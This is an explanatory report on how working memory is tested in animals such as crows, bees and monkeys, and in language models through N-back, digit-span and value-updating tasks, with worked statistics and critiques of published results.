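Suppose a crow does 40 trials at each of three delays, with two options on every trial. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Delay | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy | Chance of scoring this high by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 36 | 90% | About 1 in 11 million |
| 5 seconds | 30 | 75% | About 1 in 900 |
| 20 seconds | 22 | 55% | About 1 in 3 |

The last column comes from the binomial distribution. If the crow guesses, each trial is like a coin toss, and the probability of at least $k$ correct answers is

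$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{40}\binom{40}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{40}$$

With 40 trials, the crow needs at least 26 correct choices to score above chance at the usual 5% significance level. It does so easily at delays of 0 and 5 seconds but not at 20. It may still have remembered something after 20 seconds, because a crow whose true accuracy is 60% would reach 26 only about one time in three, and a score of 22 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 69%. An experimenter interested in the 20-second delay should run more trials there.

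The experimenter should also score trials with the match on the left separately from those with the match on the right. Suppose the matching picture was on the left in 20 of the 40 trials with a 20-second delay, and the crow chose correctly on 18 of those but on only 4 of the other 20. It then pecked left on 34 of the 40 trials, so its overall score of 55% mostly reflects a habit of pecking left.

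A plot of accuracy against delay is called a forgetting curve. The invented scores lie close to an exponential decay towards 50%, where $t$ is the delay in seconds:

$$\text{accuracy}(t)=50\%+40\%\times e^{-t/10.6}$$

This gives 75% correct at 5 seconds and 56% at 20, so the crow's advantage over guessing halves about every seven seconds. The curve's starting height and rate of decline can change separately. If a drug made the curve steeper without changing its starting height, Paule and colleagues would conclude that the crow was forgetting faster. If the whole curve moved down without becoming steeper, the drug probably affected how well the crow took in the sample. Paule and colleagues consider the result hard or impossible to interpret when both change. They also warn that animals take a moment to respond even when the delay is zero, and that scores near 100% or near chance can hide real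 differences.

The crow's score of 75% could mean that it had a rather weak memory of the sample on every trial, or that it remembered the sample perfectly on 20 trials and guessed on the other 20, getting half of those right. The curve doesn't show which of these happened, or what the crow remembered and how it did so.

### Using the body to remember

The American psychologist Walter Hunter was one of the first to study how animals get across a delay. For the experiments that Hunter (1913), in *The delayed reaction in animals and children*, published as his doctoral thesis, he trained his subjects to go to whichever of three boxes was lit. He then turned the light off and held them back for a while before letting them choose. He reported these maximum delays:

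| Subjects | Longest delay | Did they have to keep facing the right box? |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 10 seconds | Yes |
| Raccoons | 25 seconds | Usually, but not always |
| Dogs | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Children | 25 minutes | No |

Dogs managed much longer delays than raccoons, but they did it by keeping their bodies pointed at the right box. Graham's memoir *Walter Samuel Hunter* (1958) describes the rat as "following his nose". A raccoon could sometimes turn away and still choose correctly after a shorter delay, which is better evidence that it remembered something. Hunter later found that his infant daughter, aged 13 to 16 months, could also choose correctly after her body had changed position.

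Hunter called what the raccoons and children used a "symbolic process". In *A Reply to Professor Cole*, he wrote that it was very probably a feeling of bodily position or movement that had become associated with the light and that the animal could revive. He did not mean a mental picture of the light. Other researchers looked for simpler cues, such as the warmth of the lamp or a smell from the box, and not everyone accepted that Hunter had ruled out smell.

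Nieder traces delayed matching back to Hunter, but in Hunter's task the animal knew where to go before the delay began. Paule and colleagues call this a delayed response. In delayed matching, the animal learns where the matching picture is only when the options appear, so it can't solve the task by waiting near the right place.

In a matching test, an animal can still use its own movements to keep track of the sample. A pigeon could bob its head after a red sample and stand still after a green one, then use what it is doing to choose. According to Paule and colleagues, pigeons in the original delayed matching experiment developed strategies of this sort, and their accuracy improved considerably. One control is to give the animal something neutral to do during the delay, such as making a rat keep poking its nose into a central food cup. A better check is to record what the animal does and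 see whether it predicts the answer. When experimenters recorded rats pressing inactive levers during the delay, the presses looked like rehearsal but had little relationship to accuracy.

Filming the choice itself can also reveal strategies that scores alone would not. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, filmed bees on a task that seemed to require the concepts "above" and "below". The bees solved it without either concept by inspecting parts of the patterns in a regular order as they flew.

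### Preparing, recognising and associating

An animal may also decide what to do as soon as it sees the sample and then delay the action. Nieder gives the example of male zebrafish that swim towards the larger of two groups of females after a wait. The fish could choose the direction while both groups were visible, so Nieder does not count this as working memory. Shuffling the sides on which the choices appear in a matching test prevents the animal from preparing a movement to one side.

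The crow can still prepare in a more general way. On seeing red, it could settle on "peck red when it comes" and forget the sample. It would then be remembering an instruction across the delay, but not necessarily the picture. An experimenter can make such preparation harder by revealing the rule only after the delay. For example, a high tone might tell the crow to choose the matching picture, and a low tone the other one. The crow then needs to remember the sample, because it cannot know in advance which picture to choose. Nieder reports that monkeys and crows have learned versions of the task with changing rules.

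Familiarity is harder to exclude. In a non-matching test with new objects, the animal can choose whichever object seems less familiar, even if it has not kept the sample in mind. Reusing the same few objects makes them all familiar, but the animal can then choose the one that seems most recent. To prevent this, the experimenter can show the wrong option during the delay. For example, a crow sees a red sample, then green, and then has to choose between red and green. If it goes by recency, it will wrongly pick green. Success on these trials is fairly strong evidence that the crow has kept track of which picture was the sample.

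The associative explanation of such choices is that each sight of a picture leaves a memory trace that weakens with time, and the animal learns to peck the picture with the stronger trace. A trace can remain without being actively maintained, so an animal could pass an ordinary matching test without using working memory in this report's sense.

An animal may also learn the correct response to each combination of sample and display instead of learning to match. With two pictures and two sides, there are only four combinations, so a pigeon could learn "after red, with red on the left, peck left" and three similar rules. To check for this, the experimenter runs a transfer test, introducing pictures the animal has never seen and scoring its first choices before it can learn from new rewards. A pigeon that gets 90% with the old pictures and 50% with new ones has learned responses to particular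 pictures, not a general matching rule. It still had to remember which sample it saw, so failing the transfer test doesn't show that it lacked working memory.

### Bees, pigeons and people

*Visual working memory in decision making by honey bees* (Zhang, Bock and colleagues, 2005) describes a delayed matching test in a wooden tunnel. Each bee flew through a hole in a patterned partition, then reached a chamber with two exits and had to take the one with the same pattern to get its reward. According to Science News' *Little Brains That Could*, the bees first learned to choose correctly about three times out of four, and the experimenters then lengthened the tunnel beyond the partition to increase the delay.

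Zhang and colleagues found that the bees' performance fell roughly exponentially as the delay grew. The bees still did better than chance after 5 seconds but no better than chance by an average delay of 8.68 seconds. A longer tunnel also meant a longer flight, so flying rather than the passage of time may have caused some of the decline.

In a more informative experiment, the bees flew past two patterns, only one of which was relevant. They learned to use the relevant pattern when it always came first or always came second. When it came first, a bee that simply preferred the more recent pattern would choose wrongly. The bees also transferred this learning to patterns they had never seen. A simple preference for recent or familiar patterns is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Thomas Collett, who studies insect navigation, told Science News that it was unclear which cues the bees used.

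*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* attributes these abilities to the last common ancestor of all four groups. But bees and people could have evolved similar abilities separately, and a forgetting curve cannot show which happened. Nieder's review found only weak evidence of working memory in fish.

Lind, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2015) give the best overview of species differences in *Animal memory*. They combined over 90 data sets from delayed matching tests with 25 species of birds, mammals and bees. For each data set, they estimated the highest possible accuracy with no delay and how fast accuracy fell as the delay grew. They found little evidence that the species differed at zero delay. Pigeons did worse than mammals at longer delays, but they were the only bird studied extensively, so the result may not hold for birds in general. Monkeys and apes did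 not stand out. Memory spans ranged from a few seconds to several minutes. This fits the bees' result and the earlier experiments in which pigeons' accuracy approached chance after 10 to 12 seconds.

These spans are a poor basis for ranking species because laboratories use different pictures, rewards and amounts of training. Lind and colleagues found signs that extensive training lengthened the span, though they thought the data allowed other explanations. Differences in overall accuracy can also mislead. Paule and colleagues describe a study of ageing in which the previous trial seemed to confuse old rats much more than young rats. The young rats were also more accurate overall, so the experimenters gave them longer delays until their forgetting curves matched those of the old rats. The difference in confusion then disappeared.

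An animal with a short span in a matching test may still remember other things for much longer. Lind and colleagues suggest that animals have specialised memory systems for things that matter in their lives, such as hidden food, and can remember these for days or months. They think animals soon forget most other events, such as seeing a coloured light in a laboratory.

According to *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, people can easily perform delayed matching tests without errors after 48 hours, while the accuracy of other animals drops rather quickly even after short delays. But a person can say "the red triangle" to herself and remember it as a fact. The 48-hour result therefore compares human long-term memory with whatever the animal used for a few seconds, which is little evidence of whose working memory is better.

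*Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) brings together 108 experiments on how 14 species of birds and mammals remember order. The animals often confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or with two green lights. Some of these errors lasted through thousands of trials. Memory traces would explain this pattern. After red and then green, both colours have left a trace, and the green one is a little stronger. After green and then red, the red trace is a little stronger. The animal can learn to use this difference, but it is small and easy to miss.

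Researchers still disagree about how general this limit is. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) connects it to the demands of remembering information in order, and *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* discusses memory traces as an explanation for apparent successes in several species. But *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025) reports that both people and chimpanzees were better at telling sequences apart when the task was framed causally or logically. If so, some of the animals' failures may come from testing them with lights whose order means nothing to them.

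### What brain damage shows about the tests

Researchers have used both delayed response and delayed non-matching tests to study memory. In both, an animal must choose correctly after a delay, but damage to different parts of the brain impairs performance on each, which suggests that they measure different things.

In the spatial version of delayed response, a monkey sees a cue in one place and must reach or look there after the delay. Bizon and colleagues report that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front and side of the brain, disrupts performance in monkeys and people. Researchers recording from this area found that some neurons kept firing throughout the delay, each most strongly for a particular location. Funahashi treats this firing as a likely mechanism for holding locations in working memory.

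Both findings can be explained in other ways. The monkey will move to the place where the cue appeared, so the neurons may be preparing that movement. A matching test with shuffled sides avoids this problem, because the monkey cannot know during the delay where to move. Nieder notes that neurons in birds also stay active through the delay, which most researchers take as a sign that the bird is keeping the information active.

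Prefrontal damage can affect more than memory. Levy (2023), in *The prefrontal cortex*, describes patients with severe damage who grasped an examiner's hands after being asked not to, even though they could repeat the instruction. A monkey with similar damage might remember where the cue was but be unable to stop itself from going to the place that was rewarded on the previous trial. An experimenter can check whether its errors cluster at the previously rewarded place.

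*Quality Controls* recounts how Mortimer Mishkin used the non-matching test with new objects on monkeys with damage to the hippocampus, the amygdala or both. These two structures lie deep in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. Monkeys with damage to both did well after a 10-second delay, so they knew the rule, wanted the reward and could tell the objects apart. Their scores fell dramatically when he used longer delays or gave them lists of objects to remember. Damage to only one structure did not have this severe effect.

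Mishkin compared the monkeys to H.M., a patient who could barely form new memories of facts and events after surgery on both temporal lobes. Non-matching with new objects became a standard way to study recognition memory and amnesia in animals. Mishkin's anatomical conclusion has held up less well than the test, because the surgery had not removed exactly the structures he named. Later experimenters removed the neighbouring entorhinal and perirhinal cortex instead, and many researchers came to see damage there as the main cause of the impairment.

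Whether Mishkin's monkeys passed the test depended on the delay. After 10 seconds, a monkey could succeed with working memory or a fresh sense of familiarity. With a long delay or a long list, it had to recognise an object that it had probably stopped thinking about. Passing at a short delay is therefore evidence of a different ability from passing at a long one, even though the rule, objects and reward are the same.

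Tests for rodents are even harder to assign to one kind of memory. In delayed alternation, a rat gets food for entering the arm of a maze that it did not choose last time. Bizon and colleagues report that this is impaired by damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, to the hippocampus (especially with longer delays), and to several other areas, including parts of the balance system. In one radial maze task, damage to the hippocampus caused errors whatever the delay. Temporarily switching off part of the prefrontal cortex caused errors when the rats had to use what they remembered, but not while they were learning which arms had food. Researchers call all of these working memory tasks because the relevant arm changes from trial to trial. To work out what the rat was doing, a reader has to check the delay, the objects or places used, and when the rat could have chosen its response.

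### Monkeys that decline a test

The invented crow that scored 75% after five seconds may have remembered the sample on half of the trials and guessed on the rest. If it could tell when it had forgotten the sample, it could score higher by declining to answer on those trials. Robert Hampton gave rhesus monkeys this option in an experiment published in 2001.

The monkeys did a delayed matching test. On some trials, they could decline it for a food they liked less, while on others they had to take it. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, they became less accurate as the delays grew and declined tests at long delays. But when they were free to decline, they stayed accurate even at long delays on the tests they accepted. Many researchers take this as evidence of metamemory, or knowledge of what one does and does not remember.

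A simpler explanation is that the monkeys had learned that tests after long delays seldom earned a reward. They would then decline more often as the delay increased, without knowing anything about their own memory. Researchers can check this by comparing scores on accepted and compulsory tests at the same delay. If the crow declined based only on the length of the delay, or at random, it would score the same 75% on accepted five-second tests as on compulsory ones. If it declined exactly when it had forgotten, it would score 100% on accepted tests. Real monkeys need not reach 100%, but if they score clearly higher on accepted tests, something other than the length of the delay is guiding their choices.

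Other experiments showed no sample, and *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys then tended to decline the test. If the option to decline appears alongside the test pictures, a monkey may decline because it hesitates over the pictures. Hampton avoided this by having the monkeys decide before the pictures appeared. Funahashi describes a similar design with a delayed response. The experimenters varied the number of distractors during the delay, then sometimes let the monkey choose an easier option before it had to respond.

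Researchers have also tried more demanding versions. In one, monkeys saw six pictures, picked out one of them from a set of nine, and then bet on their answer. They chose the high-stakes option more often after correct answers than after errors. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed monkeys five images in a row and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more errors when the two images had appeared close together in the sequence, and were more likely to avoid those tests.

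The most persistent associative explanation is consistent with all of these results. A monkey that takes a test with a weak memory trace often gets nothing, while declining always brings some food. It could therefore learn through ordinary reward to decline whenever the trace is weak, just as a rat could learn to turn left whenever a light is dim. This would explain why the monkeys decline after long delays or when there was no sample, and why they do better on the tests they accept. It would also explain why the habit carries over to new pictures, since the trace of any picture can be weak. On this account, the monkey's choice depends on the state of its memory, but the monkey need not know that it has forgotten anything.

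## Memory tests in which a language model can reread the material

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot the crow's task. She types "the sample is red", waits 20 seconds, and asks whether red or green matches the sample. The wait doesn't affect the answer, because the model computes nothing between the two messages and the word "red" is still in its context window when it answers. It would do just as well after a week, so a plot of its accuracy against the delay would be flat and would not measure the model's memory.

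The tester therefore has to make the task harder in some other way:

| What she varies | Example | What a fall in accuracy could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening text | Ten pages about gardening between the sample and the question | The model makes poor use of distant text |
| Load | Fifty digits to repeat instead of five | The model cannot handle so many items at once |
| Interference | The sample changes from red to green to blue, and she asks for the latest | Similar items compete with one another |
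| Manipulation | Digits to repeat in reverse order | The model can find the digits but has trouble rearranging them |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (weights). All six repeated 50 digits in order almost perfectly, whereas people usually manage about seven. With 15 digits in reverse order, accuracy ranged from 0% for Qwen2-7B to 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. People usually manage about five in reverse, so the better models still far outperformed people, but all six were less accurate at reversing 15 digits than at repeating 50.

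The N-back test combines load with interference, and researchers disagree about what language models' scores on it mean.

### Running and scoring an N-back test

In a 2-back test, the subject sees letters one at a time and says whether each one is the same as the letter two places earlier. Here is a short sequence with one match and one lure, a letter that repeats an earlier one at the wrong distance:

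| Position | Letter | Letter two places earlier | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | none | No match |
| 2 | r | none | No match |
| 3 | k | k | Match |
| 4 | t | r | No match |
| 5 | s | k | No match |
| 6 | m | t | No match |
| 7 | t | s | No match (lure: t appeared three places earlier) |

A subject who answers "match" at position 7 probably remembers the earlier t but not its position. The same answer at position 6 would be a different kind of mistake, because m has not appeared before.

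Accuracy is a poor score for this test. Sequences often have 24 letters and 8 matches, so a subject who always answers "no match" gets 67% right. Researchers usually prefer sensitivity, or $d'$, which compares the hit rate $H$ (how often the subject answers "match" to a match) with the false-alarm rate $F$ (how often it answers "match" to anything else):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. If a subject answers "match" 60% of the time regardless of the letter, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 60%, so its $d'$ is zero.

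Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gives figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. On a 2-back test it had a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 22%:

$$d' = z(0.81)-z(0.22) = 0.88-(-0.77) = 1.65$$

This apparently moderate success depends on the kind of non-match used. The model answered "match" to 81% of the lures that were one place off, the same rate as for real matches, but to only 6% of the other non-matches. Its $d'$ is therefore zero if all the non-matches are such lures, and about 2.4 if none are. Its answers depended on whether a letter had appeared recently, but hardly at all on its exact position in the sequence. Sequences without lures would not reveal this, so testers should include lures and score them separately.

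### ChatGPT's apparent limit of three

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the N-back test to GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each N from 1 to 3, they ran 50 sequences of 24 letters, sending one letter per message. The model replied with "m" for a match or a dash for no match. Its $d'$ fell as N rose and was around 1 at N = 3. Because they had chosen a $d'$ of 1 as the cut-off, they concluded that the model's working memory capacity was about three. People's scores also tend to fall sharply at 3-back.

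The number three depends on the cut-off, and a stricter one would have given a smaller capacity. GPT-4 did far better, but the study could not measure its limit because testing it beyond N = 3 cost too much. In a spatial version, the model had to track an X that moved around a grid. It did better with larger grids, which is hard to explain if memory has a fixed number of slots. Gong and colleagues suggest that the positions may have interfered less with one another when there were more of them.

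They also asked the model to explain its reasoning, and its limit on the letter task stayed at about three. However, the instructions told it to answer first and explain afterwards. A model produces its text in order, so an explanation can't improve the answer before it, though it may help with later ones. A test of the effect of reasoning should have the model reason before it answers.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, offered a simpler explanation for the low scores, which was that some models were doing the wrong task. They used the same letter sequences but had the models name both letters in each answer, as in "t and s are different". This shows which earlier letter the model has picked out. The table gives the share of answers in which it picked the right one:

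| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weaker models, from 8 to 32 billion parameters | 100% | 9–15% | 8–22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Hu and Lewis examined one of the weaker models, Qwen 1.5 14B. When they gave it a 2-back or 3-back task, it kept comparing each letter with the one just before it, which is the 1-back task. They then gave it short practice sequences with corrections, as an experimenter would with a confused volunteer. After ten of these, it still had not given two correct answers in a row. Its low score is therefore very weak evidence of how many letters it could have remembered.

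Gemma 2 27B began by doing the 2-back task but drifted towards the 1-back task about halfway through. It drifted because its earlier answers stayed in the context window, where they worked like examples to follow. When Hu and Lewis filled the history with 1-back answers, the model became more likely to continue in the same way. Tests on animals do not have this source of error, because an animal cannot reread its earlier answers.

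Llama 3.1 70B followed the instructions throughout. At 10-back, it named the right letter 57% of the time, and 72% of the time after seeing worked examples of all the easier versions. Its accuracy at saying "identical" or "different" was 72% without those examples and 85% with them. Answering "different" every time would score 67%, only five points below the model's accuracy without examples. The first ten letters of a 24-letter sequence have no letter ten places earlier, so a tester should score only the remaining 14.

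These results undermine the claim that GPT-3.5 could hold about three letters in working memory. They don't show that Llama 3.1 70B would have done as well under the original rules, because naming the earlier letter splits the task into two easier steps. The model first writes the letter down, then compares two adjacent letters in the text.

### Blurred attention or competing letters

A model that understands the task still tends to do worse as N grows, although every letter remains in its context window. Gong and Zhang proposed in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* that self-attention was responsible. If a model cannot clearly distinguish the letter two places back from the letter three places back, some of its attention will go to the wrong one.

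But these models' design does not make such errors inevitable. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found that a two-layer model could learn to solve working memory tasks perfectly. Large models trained on ordinary text did worse as the load increased, and their errors were biased towards recent items.

Gong explains why two layers are enough when one is not. A single layer of attention returns a weighted average of the letters it draws on, and this doesn't show whether two letters are the same, just as an average of 5 doesn't show whether two numbers are equal. A one-layer model can get round this only if a match changes where it attends. With two layers, the first can copy the letter from N places back alongside the current letter, and the second can compare them. In small models that Gong trained on the task, $d'$ fell from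 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6 with one layer, but stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 with two layers and a learned code for position.

Gong then tested 15 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. To stop the models from drifting after their own mistakes, he showed the correct answer beside every earlier letter. The answers in only 14 of 90 cases fitted another N better than the one he had set, and all 14 came from small models at N = 4 or above. Median $d'$ was 2.57 at N = 1, 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. At 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place off, against 4% of other non-matches.

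Gong wanted to know whether attention went to the wrong letter, or found the right one and something else went wrong. He identified the heads (a layer's parallel lookups) that mattered most for the task. When a model missed a real match, these heads had usually found the right letter. They gave more weight to a neighbouring line on only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. In many of the other misses, the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. In the rest, it pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

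On 91% to 96% of the trials where a model fell for a lure, a neighbouring line, usually the lure's own, received more attention than the correct position. The heads seem to attend to the place where the current letter last appeared, which on these trials was the lure. The claim that attention finds the right letter is therefore true of missed matches but not of lure errors, the ones that make the models look most human.

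To find out whether the models had any record of the lure's true position, Gong trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell matches from lures. He scored it by how often it rated a random match above a random lure, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe's median score was 1.00 at 2-back and 0.98 at 3-back, while the models' own preferences scored 0.63 and 0.58. Even when a model mistook a lure for a match, the probe correctly called it a lure 95% of the time at 2-back and 86% at 3-back. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about position that their answers made little use of. The models may not have been able to use it easily, though, since Gong had used the correct answers to train the probe for this task.

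### Changing the model's internal activity

Gong also altered the models while they were running, which gives better evidence of what causes the errors. One intervention sharpened the attention of the three most important heads by dividing their scores by a number below 1 before the scores became shares. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 0 and 0, dividing by 0.67 raises the first position's share from about 79% to about 91%. If blurred attention caused the errors, this should have reduced them considerably.

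In another intervention, he located the part of the model's internal activity that records each letter's identity. He then halved it for every earlier letter except the one at the correct distance, so that the model could still process the other letters' positions but had a weaker record of their identities.

| Change to the model | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
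| Fade the identity of every earlier letter except the right one | +0.60 |
| Fade random information of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the identity of the right letter instead | −1.54 |

Fading the other letters improved $d'$ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At 2-back and 3-back, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, $d'$ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, which is higher than its $d'$ at 2-back without fading.

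Gong concludes that the models locate the right letter and then misread it because of interference from the others. The large gain from fading the other letters supports this less than it seems to, because the experimenter has to tell the software which letter is right, and finding that letter is a large part of the task. On a lure trial, the procedure also fades the lure, which would help a model whether it had attended to the wrong place or had found the right letter and misread it. Sharpening attention can't help a head that already points at the lure. The interventions do show that competing letters cause many of the errors and that blurred attention causes few. Gong also tried an intervention like that of Xiong and colleagues, removing a single direction in the activity where the model gives its answer, but this raised $d'$ by only 0.11.

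The account also may not extend to larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B, the heads that Gong tracked attended elsewhere on 68% of missed matches at 2-back and 51% at 3-back, far above the medians. Disabling the main heads also harmed performance less in larger models, which suggests that these models spread the task over more heads and that tracking five shows only part of the process.

### Old values and new values

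Interference is easier to study in a test that doesn't involve counting backwards. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes one in which the model reads a stream of updates, such as "tools: plunger; landform: plain; tools: ruler; landform: valley; tools: hammer", and then has to give the latest value for each category. In this example, the latest tool is "hammer".

Wang and Sun used 46 categories and gave each between 3 and 400 values in shuffled order. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling of the updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the length of the text constant, so text length alone did not explain the decline. Instructions to ignore the outdated values barely helped.

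Psychologists call this proactive interference, because old information gets in the way of new. It affects people too, but Wang and Sun cite earlier experiments in which people's performance levelled off after a certain amount of interference. They suggest that people, unlike language models, can detach an outdated value from its category before storing the new one. The human experiments were on a much smaller scale than Wang and Sun's longest streams, which contained 18,400 pairs.

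New information can also disrupt memory of old information, which is called retroactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, compared the two kinds of interference by giving models identical streams and asking for either the first value or the latest. They obtained complete results for 39 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300 values, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

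All 39 models did better when asked for the first value than for the latest one. By contrast, people who learn pairs of words usually forget the old pairing more readily than the new one. When the models got the latest value wrong, they gave another value from the same category 56% of the time. When they got the first value wrong, they gave no value about half of the time. They hardly ever gave a value that was not in the stream.

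Part of the asymmetry may come from the layout. Chattaraj and Raj describe 46 initial pairs followed by shuffled updates, which would put all the first values together at the start and scatter the latest ones. If the order is random, finding the latest value for all 46 categories means going back about 200 pairs from the end on average, so the first values would be easier to find. Wang and Sun's results suggest that layout matters, because when the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold and then collapsed. A fairer comparison would also put the latest values together at the end.

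The results for individual models also need to be read with care. Chattaraj and Raj combine accuracy at all levels into one score with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly balanced, with 178 for first values and 170 for latest ones, while o1 scored 186 and 22. But GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1, although it recalled only 38% of first values at the highest level and o1 recalled all of them. It is hard to see how the two models' scores could be equal if they cover all levels. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted old values better, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship with size.

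More than 97% of the models' wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty, whereas Hampton's monkeys declined many of the tests they would probably have failed. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the monkeys earned food for declining and the models had no reason to decline.

### Results on newer models

The N-back experiments by Gong and by Hu and Lewis used models from 2024 or earlier. Chattaraj and Raj tested the leading models of 2025, which still had trouble with the latest value. Little evidence is available for 2026. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) includes N-back and digit spans in a larger set of tests, along with a task in which the model must track where people are as they move around. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (2026) extends the spatial version to models that take images. Neither paper gives a reason to assume that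 a current flagship model would fail in the same way as a 14-billion-parameter model.

*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* covers 15 models that it describes as frontier models. They were nearly perfect at repeating digits in order, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to reverse them. This agrees with what de Langis and colleagues found in smaller open models, and suggests that rearranging items remains difficult even when storing them is trivial.

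Reasoning traces complicate any test of a newer model. A model that can write before it answers may number the letters, "1 k, 2 r, 3 k", and count back two places. Psychologists would not accept this as a measure of working memory if a person did it with pencil and paper. Testers should therefore report whether they allowed a trace and, if possible, run the test both with and without one. A trace does not guarantee success. The six reasoning models in Chattaraj and Raj's study were better than the other models at recalling first values, but o1 came 35th out of 39 at recalling the latest ones.

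### Working memory or imperfect lookup

The best argument for calling this working memory comes from research on people. On one theory, human working memory is limited because items compete when a person tries to use them, and this competition causes lure errors. The models make similar errors, and they perform better when the competing items are removed. Gong, and Xiong and colleagues, both see a resemblance to the human limit.

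However, a score can fall as N rises for different reasons. Gong also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a fixed-size list of numbers forward and cannot look back at the text. With 512 numbers, an LSTM had a $d'$ of at least 7.9 at every N. With 32 numbers, its $d'$ fell from 8.2 at N = 1 to 1.8 at N = 6, so making the store smaller was enough to produce the decline. The 15 language models' scores also fell, although every letter was still available to them. A tester could not tell from the scores alone whether a system had too little storage or had failed to look up a letter that was still available.

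Other results are also evidence against a general, human-like capacity. De Langis and colleagues found human-like scores on the N-back test, but the models they tested matched or beat typical human scores on the other working memory tasks. People with better working memory also tend to do better on a card-sorting task where the rule changes without warning, and all the models scored well below people on it. The N-back scores are themselves hard to interpret because they are plain accuracies. Llama-3.1-8B got 67% at 3-back, which is what a model would get by always answering "no match" if a third of the letters were matches.

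Xiong and colleagues also report that models with better working memory scores do better on standard benchmarks, and *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* finds a similar link with tests of abstract reasoning. Such a link is part of the evidence that working memory supports intelligence in people, but it is much weaker evidence in language models, because larger and better-trained models tend to improve at almost everything, including largely unrelated tasks.

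The context window is too large to count as working memory, and the model doesn't have to keep its contents active. In these experiments, the closest thing to a small, active store is the model's internal activity while it computes one answer, when several letters are present at once and interfere with each other. But the model can rebuild this activity from the text for the next answer, whereas a person who loses track of the letters in an N-back test cannot get them back. Carruthers notes that a full distraction should erase working memory, so a tester could insert a page of unrelated text in one condition and a page of similar items in another. If only the similar items lower the model's score, the model is probably confusing items it can still look up.

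On present evidence, imperfect lookup is the better description of what language models do in these tests. The N-back and updating tests show that the models are often bad at selecting one item among similar ones, which matters to anyone who uses them to track a patient's readings or the latest version of a contract. The results offer almost no support for Nieder's inference from working memory to consciousness. That would need a test that keeps the information out of the text. *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) attempts such a test by asking models to hold on to something that the context never states.

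## Memory tests in which the answer is never written down

A tester can keep the answer out of the text by letting the model choose it. The tester asks a chatbot to think of a number from 1 to 10 without naming it, and the chatbot replies that it has one. The tester then asks, "Is it 7?" A person playing this game honestly has to remember the number. A chatbot that really has a number needs hidden state, which is information that lasts from one turn to the next without appearing in the text the model rereads.

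An ordinary chat model asked to think of a number has nowhere to store its choice. Its weights don't change during the game, and the text contains only the request and a reply such as "Got it, I've thought of a number." Random sampling can't store a hidden choice either, because every sampled token goes into the text. If two conversations contain exactly the same words, the model has the same probability of answering "yes" in both, so it can't have settled on 4 in one and 7 in the other. A reasoning model can write "7" in its reasoning trace before it replies, but the choice is lost if the software deletes the trace before the next turn.

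### Guessing a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, a revised version of the 2025 paper, gave the guessing game to 17 models. For each number from 1 to 10, they ran 200 separate conversations and asked only about that number. If a player picks her number before she hears the question and answers honestly, her chance of saying "yes" to 7 equals her chance of having picked 7. She always picks exactly one number, so her chances of saying "yes" must sum to one over the ten questions:

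$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes}\mid\text{asked about } i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{picked } i)=1$$

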